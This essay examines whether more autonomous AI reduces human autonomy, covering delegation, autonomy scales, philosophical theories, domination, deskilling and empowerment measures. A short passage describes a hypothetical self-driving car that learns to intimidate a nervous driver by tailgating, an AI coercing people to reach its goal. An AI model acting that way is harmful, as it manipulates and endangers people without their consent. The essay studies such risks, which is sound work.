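# Does more capable AI shrink human agency, or can it enlarge it?

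## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The tradeoff claim is the thesis in AI ethics that more autonomy for AI systems means less autonomy for people. In this debate, AI autonomy is how far a system chooses and acts without a person's input at the time, and human autonomy is governing one's own life. The claim matters more in practice now that companies sell AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks such as research, shopping or coding with little supervision. Public bodies have also written the protection of human autonomy into their AI guidelines.

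Later critics quote the wording of Floridi and Cowls (2019), *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They compared six sets of AI principles, from bodies including a House of Lords committee and the engineering association IEEE, and reduced the 47 principles they found to five, one of which is autonomy. They argue that people who adopt AI willingly give up some of their power to decide, so respecting autonomy means balancing the decisions people keep against those they hand over. They warn that "the growth in artificial autonomy may undermine the flourishing of human autonomy". Their remedy is a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people choose which tasks or decisions to hand over to an AI system and can take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot and fly the plane.

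Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, disputes a starker version of the view, in which autonomy is a zero-sum game and a robot's gain is a person's loss. Floridi and Cowls made a weaker claim, qualified with "may". They also accepted that delegating a decision means giving up some control over it, but supposed that the power to take the decision back protects the autonomy that matters. In an earlier white paper, *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, they even held that thoughtfully developed AI could multiply the possibilities for human agency.

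The stark reading still appears in recent work. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) treats human autonomy as something people trade for AI assistance: the user gets information or a finished action but practises the assisted skill less. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, includes the delegation of key decisions in its definition of lost human agency, with consequences ranging from feeling disempowered to becoming "cognitively enfeebled".

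### Necessary, usual or conditional

The slogan covers at least three theses, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

If the claim is a necessary truth, human autonomy must fall whenever AI autonomy rises, because of the nature of the two. One clear counterexample would refute this version. Prunkl argues against it in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?* and concludes that there is no inherent tradeoff. Prunkl also grants that an automated loan decision can close off a person's options, and that recommendation algorithms can keep people on social media for longer than they would approve of on reflection. Refuting the necessary version therefore doesn't show how often such harm occurs.

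Read as a tendency, the claim is that people usually lose autonomy as AI gains it, given the products companies actually sell and the habits users form. A single story can't confirm or refute a tendency, so testing the claim requires data from large, reasonably typical groups of users and some idea of how the same people would have fared without the AI.

Read as conditional, the claim holds for some tasks, users and designs and fails for others. An experiment can test this version by changing one condition, such as whether the person can undo what the system did, and keeping everything else fixed. Floridi and Cowls are probably best read this way, since they make so much depend on whether people can reverse the delegation. The conditional version is also the one that a designer or regulator can act on.

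### Capability, autonomy and permission

"More advanced AI" is also ambiguous. It can refer to a system's capability (how well it can perform tasks, regardless of what its owners permit it to decide), its autonomy, or the permission people have given it to make decisions. These vary separately, as they do in some ordinary software.

A chess engine on a laptop plays better than the world champion, but in analysis mode it only lists promising moves with a score for each, and a person chooses which one to play. It has superhuman capability and almost no autonomy. This is decision support, in which the system advises and a person decides. A cheap thermostat has little capability, since it only measures one temperature and works one switch, but it runs the heating all night without anyone's involvement. Permission also differs from autonomy. A shopkeeper may authorise her stock software to reorder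 goods without sign-off but still, out of habit, check and place every order herself, so the software has wide permission and little autonomy. Software can also act without permission. In a report that *Unmitigated?* quotes, Salesforce warns that automated email exchanges could send messages that no sales manager has approved.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement, and argues that this is a design decision they can make independently of the agent's capability. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised all day, while one with a browser, a code editor and the user's files can be designed to ask the user before every step.

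Researchers often blur the distinction between capability and autonomy when they measure autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. For example, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) groups tasks by complexity, computes an agent's success rate in each group, and defines the agent's autonomy level as the highest complexity at which that rate clears a chosen threshold. This measure is useful for deciding which tasks to automate. But it rates a more capable model as more autonomous even if a person has to approve everything the model does. Anyone who combines this definition with the tradeoff claim will conclude that every gain in capability reduces human autonomy, even though the measure includes no data about people. *Separating Capability from Permission*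 (2026) avoids this problem by grading what agents can do, from simple forecasting models up to systems fit to act as managers, separately from what their owners allow.

### What a person stands to lose

Human agency is a person's power to set aims and act effectively on them. Human autonomy requires more than that. Philosophers disagree about the details, but Formosa draws three requirements from their theories.

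Competence means having the abilities that self-government requires: reflecting critically on one's values, adopting goals, and trusting oneself to carry them out. Someone who can no longer compare two mortgages without help has lost a little competence in that area of life. Authenticity means that the values and desires a person acts on are her own and not the product of manipulation or pressure. The remaining requirement is an adequate range of options. Formosa illustrates it with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man in a pit, who makes choices all day but has almost no autonomy because he can choose only whether to eat, sleep or scratch his left ear, now or a little later.

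Machines have nothing that corresponds to this. Prunkl points out that software is called "autonomous" only because it runs without an operator's control, and that the likeness to human autonomy is superficial at best. A thermostat that switches on the heating by itself acquires none of its owner's competence, authentic values or options, contrary to the zero-sum picture, in which a single stock of autonomy passes from people to machines. If human autonomy does fall when machines act alone, some further mechanism must cause it, such as lost practice, manipulation or fewer choices, and researchers can look for each of these.

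### Must decide, may intervene, cannot intervene

Engineers describe a person's role in a decision involving an AI system in three ways. She is in the loop if nothing happens until she decides, on the loop if the system acts unless she stops it, and out of the loop if it acts and she has no say. Formosa imagines a household robot that offers advice about clothes only when its owner asks, calls the emergency services after a fall unless the owner cancels within ten seconds, and regularly reports its location to the manufacturer whatever the owner wants. A single machine can put its owner in all three positions, so it makes little sense to assign the whole machine one rank.

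Experimenters can vary how much control people have over an AI agent without changing the underlying system. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) did this with an agent that wrote messages for participants. In one condition, the agent sent nothing until the participant had approved or edited it. In another, it ran the entire conversation while the participant could only watch. In an intermediate condition, the agent handled most messages but left the critical ones to the participant. The experiment studied privacy and trust, but the same manipulation could be used to test the tradeoff claim.

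Two cautions apply to any such test. First, a person's formal position may differ from her real one. People tend to over-rely on automation, and someone who approves every suggestion without reading it is effectively out of the loop. Second, a person's position at the moment of action differs from her standing power over the arrangement. For example, nobody can veto an airbag as it fires. Floridi and Cowls ask for the longer-term power to withdraw the delegation, which a person can have without any say over individual acts.

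### Scales with the answer built in

The practice of placing human and machine control on a single scale goes back at least to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical review of how people control underwater vehicles and manipulators from a distance. Its ten levels became the standard scale of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers all the alternatives, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts by itself, and the levels differ only in when it informs the human: always at level 7, on request at level 8, at the computer's discretion at level 9, and never at level 10.

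So the scale mixes the choice of options, the right of approval and the supply of information. It also has no level for a machine that does nearly all the work while a person steers it closely. A researcher who ranks devices on these ten levels and then reports that human control declines as automation rises is only restating the scale's definition. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, makes this criticism at length and admits that his own textbook repeated the one-dimensional scheme. The Society of Automotive Engineers also put its six levels of self-driving cars on a single scale. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel later adapted these levels to AI agents, and the message-writing experiment took its three conditions from their version.

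The line also appears in current data collection. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, sorts them by "human agency level", on a five-step scale from the AI handling a task alone to complete human involvement. Suppose someone who cannot program asks for a working budget tool and gets one in a single reply. The conversation would probably fall at the bottom of the scale, although that person has just done something they could not do the day before. The scale measures involvement in the task, and the dispute is over whether such involvement goes along with human agency in the sense of setting aims and achieving them.

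Shneiderman instead puts automation and human control on separate axes. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low human control because there is no time for a person to step in. Riding a bicycle or playing the piano involves high control and little automation, which is how people want it. A phone camera is high on both. It sets aperture and focus and corrects for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture and can touch the spot that should be sharp.

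His most instructive example puts one task, pain relief after surgery, in all four corners:

- A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with low automation and low control.
- A machine that chooses doses from the time of day and body sensors raises the automation but leaves the patient out, and its sensors do not register how much pain the patient feels.
- A trigger in the patient's hand raises control, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose.
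- The design he prefers keeps the trigger, adds sensors and machine learning to set safe doses, and explains the limits to the patient.

The patient with this last device has more control than the patient on the drip, and the machine also does more, so automation and control can rise together. The example does not show how often they do. Shneiderman argues from selected examples and calls for objective measures of control and autonomy, which did not yet exist. He also warns against too much automation, as in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had not been trained to override its flight-control software. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) also uses two axes, but its second axis is friction, meaning deliberate obstacles that make the user stop and think. In this scheme, heavy delegation is dangerous mainly when the output arrives without friction and nothing prompts the user to check it.

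Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summaries and code as the user works | Plans and directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share | Edits the plan, divides the tasks, takes over at any time |
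| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for guidance | Comments, pauses, requests changes, but cannot take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential step | Supplies passwords, approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report | Reads the activity log, presses an emergency off-switch |

This definition separates capability from autonomy, since a very able agent can sit at level 1. It still ties AI autonomy to user involvement by defining them as opposites. The proposed way to find an agent's level in practice is an assisted evaluation, in which evaluators run the agent alone and, if it fails, add user involvement step by step until it passes. The result still depends partly on capability, because a better agent needs less help.

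Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, object that designers in regulated settings cannot choose an agent's independence and powers as freely as this suggests. The less a person takes part, the fewer errors she can catch, so an agent that runs by itself must have less reach. It might scan new legislation and post briefings, for example, but not write to official records. This is an engineering judgement not backed by measurements, and it links a machine's independence to its own powers. It does give the conditional version of the claim a plausible condition, namely what happens when the machine is wrong and nobody is in a position to notice. Safin and Balta also changed level 5 so that the human supervisor can intervene, whereas Feng and colleagues allow only an off-switch. Two studies of "level 5" agents may therefore give people quite different amounts of control.

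### Four outcomes to measure

A person's role in an AI system's decisions is at best indirect evidence of her autonomy. Four outcomes provide more direct evidence, though they may not all change in the same direction.

One thing to test is how well people do while they have the AI. This bears on human agency, the power to act effectively on one's aims, and it is the easiest to measure, because researchers can give the system to some people, withhold it from others, and compare the results. But a good result may come entirely from the AI, and a user who receives an excellent report may be unable to tell it from a bad one.

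Unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task once the AI is taken away, is one measure of competence. If it drops or never develops, the tool has caused deskilling. A student can write better essays with an AI and worse ones without it, so a study that measures only the essays written with AI will miss the loss. How much the loss matters depends on whether the student needs or values the skill and whether the tool will always be available. Shneiderman lists deskilling among the problems that remain even with good design.

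A person's options are the range of aims within their reach. In mathematical models, a related quantity called empowerment measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Counting options alone would mislead, because a man trapped in a pit gains very little from being allowed to scratch his right ear as well as his left.

The fourth test, for authenticity, is whether a person's actions fit her values, and it is the hardest to observe. Researchers can later ask people whether they stand by what they did, but someone whose values the system has reshaped may sincerely answer yes.

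## Philosophical arguments about handing decisions to machines

People hand tasks and decisions to plumbers, accountants and spouses, and hardly anyone thinks they lose their autonomy by doing so. Whether delegating to an AI system is different depends partly on what autonomy is. Philosophers broadly agree that autonomy requires competence, authenticity and adequate options. They disagree about what makes a desire or value a person's own, and about whether she has to make her own decisions or only approve of how someone else makes them.

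### What theories of autonomy imply

In procedural theories, a person's autonomy depends on how she comes to act as she does, not on what she chooses. On Harry Frankfurt's version, which Formosa summarises, people act autonomously when they act on desires that they want to have. A woman who lets an AI plan all her meals and likes being someone who doesn't fuss over food meets this standard, but a man who asks a chatbot to settle every small doubt and wishes he could stop does not. The amount delegated doesn't matter under this standard, so someone could delegate nearly everything and remain fully autonomous, provided that she wanted to have the desire to delegate.

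John Christman's version adds a test about the past. A person's values are her own if she would keep them after learning what had shaped them. Suppose the woman with the meal planner grew indifferent to food over a year of messages designed to sell her ready meals. If she would drop the attitude on learning this, her delegation was less autonomous than it felt. This test is harder to pass than Frankfurt's, and also harder to apply, because it depends on what someone would think if she had information she may never get.

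Critics of procedural theories point to people whose upbringing has left them unable to question it. The stock example is a 1950s housewife who sincerely endorses the norm that a wife should obey her husband. Substantive theories deal with her case by adding that autonomous people must also act on the right values or on valid norms. On some Kantian versions, they must act from respect for the dignity of all rational agents, including themselves. A man who sent every moral question to an AI because he thought his own judgement worthless would fail this test, even if he was content with the arrangement. Formosa notes that the difficulty for such theories is justifying one set of values as the right one.

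Joseph Raz argues that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. In his example, a man trapped in a pit has only trivial choices, such as when to scratch his ear. An AI that made that choice for him would take almost nothing from him. If it got him out, he would gain nearly all the options he lacked, even if he had no say in how it did so. If autonomy depends on the worth of the choices that remain, the number of decisions a machine takes does not determine how much autonomy a person loses.

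Relational theories count how others regard a person as part of her autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, include this in a broader model alongside the capacity for self-rule, its exercise and self-respect. A care robot might, for example, take its instructions about an old woman's bedtime from her daughter. The mother may sleep better, but the arrangement treats her as someone who cannot decide, and if she comes to believe this, she loses self-respect. Laitinen and Sahlgren would not blame the robot, since only moral agents can respect or disrespect anyone. They place the duty of respect on the people who design and use it. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, likewise holds that machines cannot take part in the exchange of reasons and blame that responsibility depends on.

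Laitinen and Sahlgren differ from Frankfurt in counting the exercise of autonomy as part of autonomy itself. On their view, a person who has every ability she needs and everyone's respect still lacks part of autonomy if she obeys an authority without forming her own view. Someone who is content to delegate her decisions can therefore lose some autonomy on their account, but not on Frankfurt's.

### Sally, Sam and the emergency call

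Formosa's main counterexample to the zero-sum picture is Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. A robot that fetches tea on request gives her a new option, though a walking aid might do the same. The more important comparison is between a robot that Sally has to steer by remote control and one that finds its own way. She makes more decisions with the first, but she has to put down her novel to make them, while the second lets her keep reading as she waits for her tea.

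Both robots bring Sally tea, but the one that does more without her input leaves her freer to do what she wants. Formosa's example is invented, but one coherent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that more robot autonomy necessarily means less human autonomy, and a robot that can avoid a cat's tail is plausible.

The rival theories of autonomy also agree about Sally. She wants to be a reader, and nothing suggests she would give up novels if she knew where her love of them came from. She now has a worthwhile option she lacked before. She gives the robot its orders. Formosa also cites some evidence that the independence a robot brings makes people in her position feel more autonomous.

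Sally has still lost control over the route, as a defender of the claim could point out. But if every decision a machine makes reduces its user's autonomy, whatever the user cares about, the claim amounts to the truism that Sally doesn't make the decisions the robot makes.

Sam, a businessman, hands over more to his robot than Sally does to hers. It reads his schedule, picks a suitable shirt and tie, brings them when it is time to dress, and orders a taxi that gets him to his meeting five minutes early, as he likes. Sally's robot finds the means to an aim she has set, but Sam's also sets small aims for him without waiting for a request. Formosa still sees a gain, because Sam spends the time on documents he wants to read before the meeting. That gain depends on what Sam values, and the same service would be a loss for a man who cared about clothes or for whom dressing was the one unhurried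 part of the day.

Corti analyses the speech and breathing of people who phone the emergency services and alerts the call handler if a caller may be having a heart attack. The handler still makes the decision. Formosa imagines a version of Corti that sends the ambulance itself, with no human say. Cases like this make the zero-sum picture attractive, because the machine now decides something the handler used to decide.

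However, that decision affects both the handler and the caller, and a single scale from human to machine control cannot represent the separate effects on each. Sending ambulances is an important part of the handler's job, so losing it gives her less control over her work, although the decision isn't about her own life, as Sally's decision about her afternoon is. The caller doesn't make the decision under either arrangement, and all his later choices depend on a quick and correct answer. If Corti alone did better than a handler with Corti's advice, the change would protect the caller's autonomy but reduce the handler's. If it did worse, both would lose autonomy.

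### Important decisions

Formosa holds that people lose some autonomy when they delegate certain decisions to a machine, even if they asked for the service and the machine chooses well, because they have less control over important parts of their lives. His examples range from an assistant that selects which phone calls to mention to one that picks whom its owner will date or which school her child will attend.

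When a person agrees to let a machine make her decisions, her consent can show that nobody has wronged her, but it doesn't settle whether she has lost agency. Governing one's own life partly means making its decisions, and a person can freely choose to make fewer of them. Similarly, voters could freely elect a ruler who had promised to abolish elections, and they would govern themselves less afterwards.

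Followers of Frankfurt can dispute this. People have long let parents or matchmakers choose a spouse for them, and someone who wholeheartedly wants this is acting on a desire she wants to have. The disagreement is about what autonomy is, so no experiment with AI will resolve it. Anyone who thinks autonomy includes exercising it will side with Formosa. But he allows that considerations such as a better outcome or a shortage of time may outweigh the loss of autonomy. A parent with one evening to compare forty schools might reasonably accept that loss.

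People also differ over which decisions are important to them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents in everyday life and work, found that participants made separate judgements about how much work an agent should do, how closely a person should stay involved, how far the agent should lead, and who should have authority over consequential decisions. They also valued some activities for the experience of taking part. Someone might hand over nearly all the work of planning a holiday but keep the choice of destination and the pleasure of browsing hotels. These preferences suggest that people don't think of delegation as a single thing they want more or less of, though they can't prove what autonomy requires.

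Formosa distinguishes between trivial and important decisions, which suggests that people can safely hand over the trivial ones. Other philosophers are less sure, because delegation may change a person's position, skills, achievements or values even when the machine works as intended.

### A helper that someone else controls

Sally's robot is probably a commercial product. Formosa points out that a software update could make such a robot less able to help its owner, whose autonomy would then depend on a profit-seeking company rather than on friends or family who may care about her. Green takes this worry much further in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, imagining a world in which people rely on AI for almost everything. They would still choose their goals but would have no means of their own to reach them. This dependence can grow even when nobody loses a skill, because when an AI system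 acquires a skill that no human ever had, everyone who wants the result needs the machine. Green calls people in this imagined world "enslaved masters", borrowing from Alexandre Kojève's reading of Hegel, in which the master depends on the slave who does the work.

If this argument applied to all dependence, it would also count against relying on others for electricity and antibiotics, which hardly anyone can make. Green accepts dependence on fire and electricity but thinks dependence on intelligence is different, because it would keep adults in the position of children whose parents do all the grown-up work. Formosa, by contrast, regards dependence as a central feature of human life and one that people often choose. Both need a way to tell harmless dependence from the kind that makes people unfree.

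One argument draws on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. On the republican view that he helped to revive, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices "with impunity and at will", whether or not they ever do. Pettit calls this domination. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies the idea to AI and repeats a standard illustration, the slave whose kindly master never interferes. Nothing obstructs the slave, but he still has to stay on the master's good side. Pettit also uses the image of a doorkeeper: open doors don't make a person free if someone can shut them more or less without penalty.

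Even if the tea arrives every afternoon for ten years, Sally lacks this kind of freedom the whole time if the company could end the service, triple the price or start selling records of her habits whenever it liked, without answering to anyone. Those who define freedom as the absence of interference would reply that an unused power matters only so far as it makes interference likely. Hamilton grants that recent research has dispelled some fears about the effects of social media algorithms, but he maintains that the power to influence people compromises their liberty anyway. Evidence that a company has behaved well therefore can't answer the charge of domination, which doesn't depend on showing that the company has behaved badly.

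The suggestion that Sally could switch to another robot resembles the suggestion that users can leave platforms they dislike, which Hamilton finds weak. Avoiding Google's data collection would mean almost disconnecting from the internet, even for work. Someone who does leave a platform is still affected by it, because she lives under politicians and laws that its users voted for. This political influence is less of a concern with a tea robot than with a news feed. But Sally would also find it hard to leave if every robot maker reserved the same powers, or if she had to spend months teaching a new robot her habits.

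A better reply is that domination can be remedied without making the machine less capable. Pettit lists protection against the powerful, regulation of how they use their resources, and new resources for the powerless. Hamilton mentions modest examples, such as the button on Apple devices that asks an app not to track its user, and calls for explanations of recommendations and for international bodies that can hold companies to account. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work he discusses, argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own and replaces the discretion of officials who may be proud or hungry. But they set conditions, for example that a bank's customers must be able to challenge an algorithm's loan decisions. Otherwise, the algorithm may just transmit the will of the people who built it.

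*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes domination as the opposite of assistance. A dominator shapes a person's conduct to suit its own goals instead of helping her advance the life she values. On either account, domination depends on who has power over the service and to what end. The company could disable the remote-controlled robot as easily as the one that finds its own way. It would have much less power over Sally if she had a fully autonomous robot that ran on her own hardware and that any mechanic could repair. Domination is a real danger of delegation, but the danger doesn't depend on how autonomous the AI is.

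### Skills that need practice

Even if the provider is blameless, people who delegate decisions could lose the abilities that self-government requires. Vallor (2013) makes this argument about soldiers and autonomous weapons in *The Future of Military Virtue*, starting from Aristotle. People become honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first with guidance from someone who is already honest, until they can judge for themselves whom to tell, when and how much. Virtue requires this moral skill, but the skill doesn't guarantee virtue, since a person can know what is right and not do it. People may lose the skill or never acquire it if machines take over the decisions that give them practice. Vallor calls this moral deskilling and thinks it remains a serious risk even if a human supervises the weapon and can intervene, presumably because watching gives less practice than deciding.

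Vallor also argues that losing moral skills would matter even if the machines performed well. Many people regret the decline of handicrafts, even though factories supply the goods, because they think it good that humans can make beautiful and useful things. She believes moral skills have far more of this intrinsic value. Formosa worries that someone who relies on a robot for most of her everyday decisions will stop trusting her own ability and become worse at deciding. Self-trust and the ability to decide are both part of competence, so this would directly reduce her autonomy.

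But Vallor grants that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on the context. Computers freed many workers from filing and copying to take on more demanding duties. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, questions whether deskilling is an appropriate concept for analysing autonomous weapons. Delegation can also leave time for practice. Formosa imagines someone who uses the time her robot saves to read a book on critical reasoning, or to talk to a friend who builds up her confidence.

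People may not use the time this way, and the economy may not reward them if they do. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) warns that current technical, political and economic conditions may disrupt the historical pattern in which automation eventually creates new fields for human expertise.

The argument about deskilling is most worrying for abilities that people use in every part of life. The robot can't deskill Sally at carrying tea, because she couldn't carry it before, and Sam will manage if he forgets how to match a tie. But someone who lets an assistant weigh every hard choice for ten years may lose the ability she needs to judge whether the assistant is any good. Philosophy can explain why losing such a general skill would matter, but finding out whether people lose it requires testing how well they perform unaided.

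### Whose achievement is it?

In 2019 the Go champion Lee Sedol announced his retirement, three years after DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten him by four games to one. He told reporters that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) fear that automation will similarly deprive people in ordinary jobs of a sense of achievement.

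"Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap" proposes that four things determine how great an achievement is: the value of the result, the person's causal role in it, what she put into it, and whether she acted voluntarily. Winning the lottery isn't an achievement, for example, because the winner gets the money by luck. The paper argues that automation tends to reduce the first three. People who only maintain the machines are like a musician's road crew, who are necessary to the concert but don't perform. People who carry out a machine's plans, such as warehouse workers following a route chosen by an algorithm, lose the creative part of the work. People who direct machines fare best, since they still design the product. But these jobs go mostly to a small elite, and even AlphaGo's designers can't take credit for its particular moves, which surprised them.

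In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) replies that automation might remove some opportunities for achievement without reducing the total. An AI that diagnoses cancer takes away one of a specialist's accomplishments, but it also lets a less skilled doctor in a remote area save patients he would otherwise have lost, and saving patients is the purpose of diagnosis. Scripter calls this achievement spread. In an achievement swap, the machine frees time for other demanding work. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had taken over difficult, tedious calculations and left economists more time for higher-level work on models, which was also difficult but more enjoyable. After cash machines arrived, bank tellers spent more time helping and advising customers.

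One objection is that an easy success is no achievement. Scripter considers a technology that lets anyone cure any disease by touch, and agrees that its users would achieve little. He thinks doctors will avoid this problem in the near and middle term, because diagnosis is only one of their many tasks and the others remain difficult. This reply depends on doctors still having difficult tasks to do, so it weakens as AI takes over more of them.

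Achievement and autonomy are also different. A person may freely choose a quiet life and achieve little, or achieve a great deal under orders. In the warehouse case, Scripter argues that choosing a path between shelves was never much of an achievement, but that the worker loses autonomy when an algorithm directs and monitors him. That seems right, but the worker never delegated anything, because it was his employer who gave the machine authority over him. The example supports an objection to machines that command people who had no say, but it doesn't show that Sally or Sam loses anything by choosing to delegate.

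### Values a person would disown

Recommendation algorithms threaten authenticity when they keep people on social media against their better judgement, as in Prunkl's example, and companies have the means to make this worse. Formosa cites a 2017 report on internal Facebook documents, according to which the company could tell when teenagers felt insecure, stressed or anxious. It could have used this to sell them things, even if it did not. Hamilton describes an experiment in which researchers changed the emotional tone of people's Facebook feeds, and the users' own posts shifted in the same direction.

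An AI assistant that selects information can also influence a user who makes every final decision herself, because she decides based on what it shows her and in what order. People also adapt their preferences to what is available, like the fox in the fable who decides he doesn't want the grapes he can't reach. Someone whose assistant only ever suggests the same three restaurants may end up preferring them.

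Frankfurt's test is poorly suited to detecting this kind of influence. An influence strong enough to give a person a desire may also make her want to have that desire, and she then passes the test. Christman's test does better because it depends on how she would react if she learned where the desire came from.

All values come from somewhere, so influence alone doesn't undermine autonomy. Formosa uses a familiar distinction between nudges that prompt people to reflect and nudges that work by avoiding reflection. A robot using the first kind might point out a likely bias in its owner's reasoning or remind her of relevant facts. Formosa also imagines a robot that detects when its owner is feeling a very strong emotion and temporarily refuses to carry out a command with serious consequences. On a procedural theory, this could make her eventual choice more authentic. But it also overrides her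 at the time, so whether the delay respects her autonomy may depend on whether she agreed to it in advance.

Manipulation doesn't require much AI autonomy, since a company can manipulate people with a fixed ranking of search results. But a system that chooses its own methods could also come to manipulate or coerce people without being instructed to. El Mhamdi and colleagues described a hypothetical example in 2017, with two self-driving cars on a narrow lane. The nervous passenger in the front car keeps braking, which delays the car behind. Without being programmed to intimidate him, the second car learns that it can shorten its journey by following so closely that he is too afraid of a collision to brake. Here a machine's freedom to choose its methods reduces a person's control. Researchers can look for comparable effects, called situational disempowerment, in conversations with chatbots.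 The natural remedy is to restrict the methods a system may use on people, which doesn't require a human to make every decision.

### The extended mind

A more radical reply to the worries about dependence and lost skill is that a tool can be part of the person who uses it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas his counterpart Inga recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what biological memory does for Inga. If an AI system can play the same role, then testing its user without it is like testing Otto without his notebook, and would show little about what that person can do in everyday life.

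Clark applies the idea to current systems in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He compares present fears to Plato's concern that writing would weaken memory, and argues that humans have always thought with the help of tools. He also mentions evidence that human Go players began to make more novel moves after programs surpassed them, a more hopeful outcome than Lee Sedol's retirement. But he says people will need new skills for judging what to rely on and when.

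Otto's notebook had features that an AI system may lack. It was always with him and easy to consult, and he automatically trusted its contents. Clark and Chalmers also suggested, with less confidence, that he must have consciously accepted the information in the past. A chatbot on a phone can be always at hand and easy to consult, but its answers are usually new to the user, so she has not already accepted them. Automatic trust in a fallible system is also undesirable, because it amounts to over-reliance, the habit of following an AI's output when it is wrong. A user who takes Clark's advice and checks the answers is treating the system as an adviser, so it looks less like a part of her mind.

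The reply works better for an AI that searches a person's own notes, which closely resembles Otto's notebook, than for one that chooses their child's school, which hardly resembles it. Even where the reply succeeds, it makes the problem of domination more serious. If Sally's memory lies partly on a company's servers, and the company can alter the service at will, then it also has power over her mind.

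### Deciding what to delegate

Floridi and Cowls give a simpler answer, that people should choose which decisions to delegate and be able to take them back. This explains why Sam's arrangement seems harmless, since he can go back to choosing his own ties tomorrow. It also makes Formosa's worry about important decisions less serious, because a person who lets an AI choose her dates gives up less if she can end the arrangement at any time.

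Being able to take back a decision is of little use to someone who can no longer make it well. In Floridi and Cowls's example of the autopilot, a pilot who hasn't flown by hand for years can still switch it off, but in an emergency that might only hand the aircraft to someone unable to fly it. She may also not know when to take over, because noticing the autopilot's mistakes requires much of the same knowledge as flying. Delegation can thus weaken the skill that was supposed to make it safe, and the pilot may never have chosen to lose that skill, since each decision to use the autopilot was sensible.

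In other cases people have the skill but exercise no real control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that a person can keep nominal authority over a decision while losing any moral connection to the result. If a system asks for approval too often, its overseers may start to approve requests by rule of thumb instead of judging each one. The paper also warns against putting people into a chain of delegation merely to take the blame, a role known as a "moral crumple zone".

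Timing also limits the power to take a decision back from an AI. A parent can take back the choice of school, but her child has already spent a year at the one the AI chose. Many of the people affected by AI decisions never had this power. Somebody else delegated the decisions that affect Corti's callers, the warehouse worker and the loan applicant. Giving the bank manager an off-switch doesn't help the applicant, who needs a right to appeal.

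These points add requirements to Floridi and Cowls's idea but don't defeat it. The pilot needs regular practice at flying by hand. Approval requests should be few enough for people to read and come before irreversible steps. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* similarly recommends agents that let users set their own approval points and keep parts of an activity for themselves.

The alternative to the machine must also still exist. Suppose that before Sally had the robot, a neighbour came every afternoon to make the tea. The robot does it so well that he stops coming, and after a few years he moves away. Sally has lost no skill, and the robot has done only what she asked. She can still send it back whenever she likes, but with the neighbour gone, she would have no tea.

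## Mathematical models of assistance and control

An engineer who wants to train a robot to protect its owner's control over her life needs a quantity the robot can compute. The usual choice is empowerment, a measure of the owner's influence over what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) devised it in *Empowerment* as a general motive for animals and robots. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person, and that Othello players do better when they have more moves available. But counting moves is too crude because several moves may have the same result, so they measured how much a later observation could reveal about what the agent had done.

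### Influence in bits

The formula comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If A is a person's action and S is the state that follows, the mutual information between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about what will happen before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference shows how strongly the outcome depends on the action. Empowerment is the highest value this difference can reach, over every way of distributing probability among the possible actions:

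Empowerment = max I(A; S), over all distributions p(A)

Empowerment is measured in bits, and one bit corresponds to a free choice between two guaranteed outcomes. A can also be a sequence of actions. In the original definition, S is what the agent senses afterwards, so influence it could never notice doesn't count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, stress that the measure concerns potential influence, whether or not the agent uses it. In their example, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

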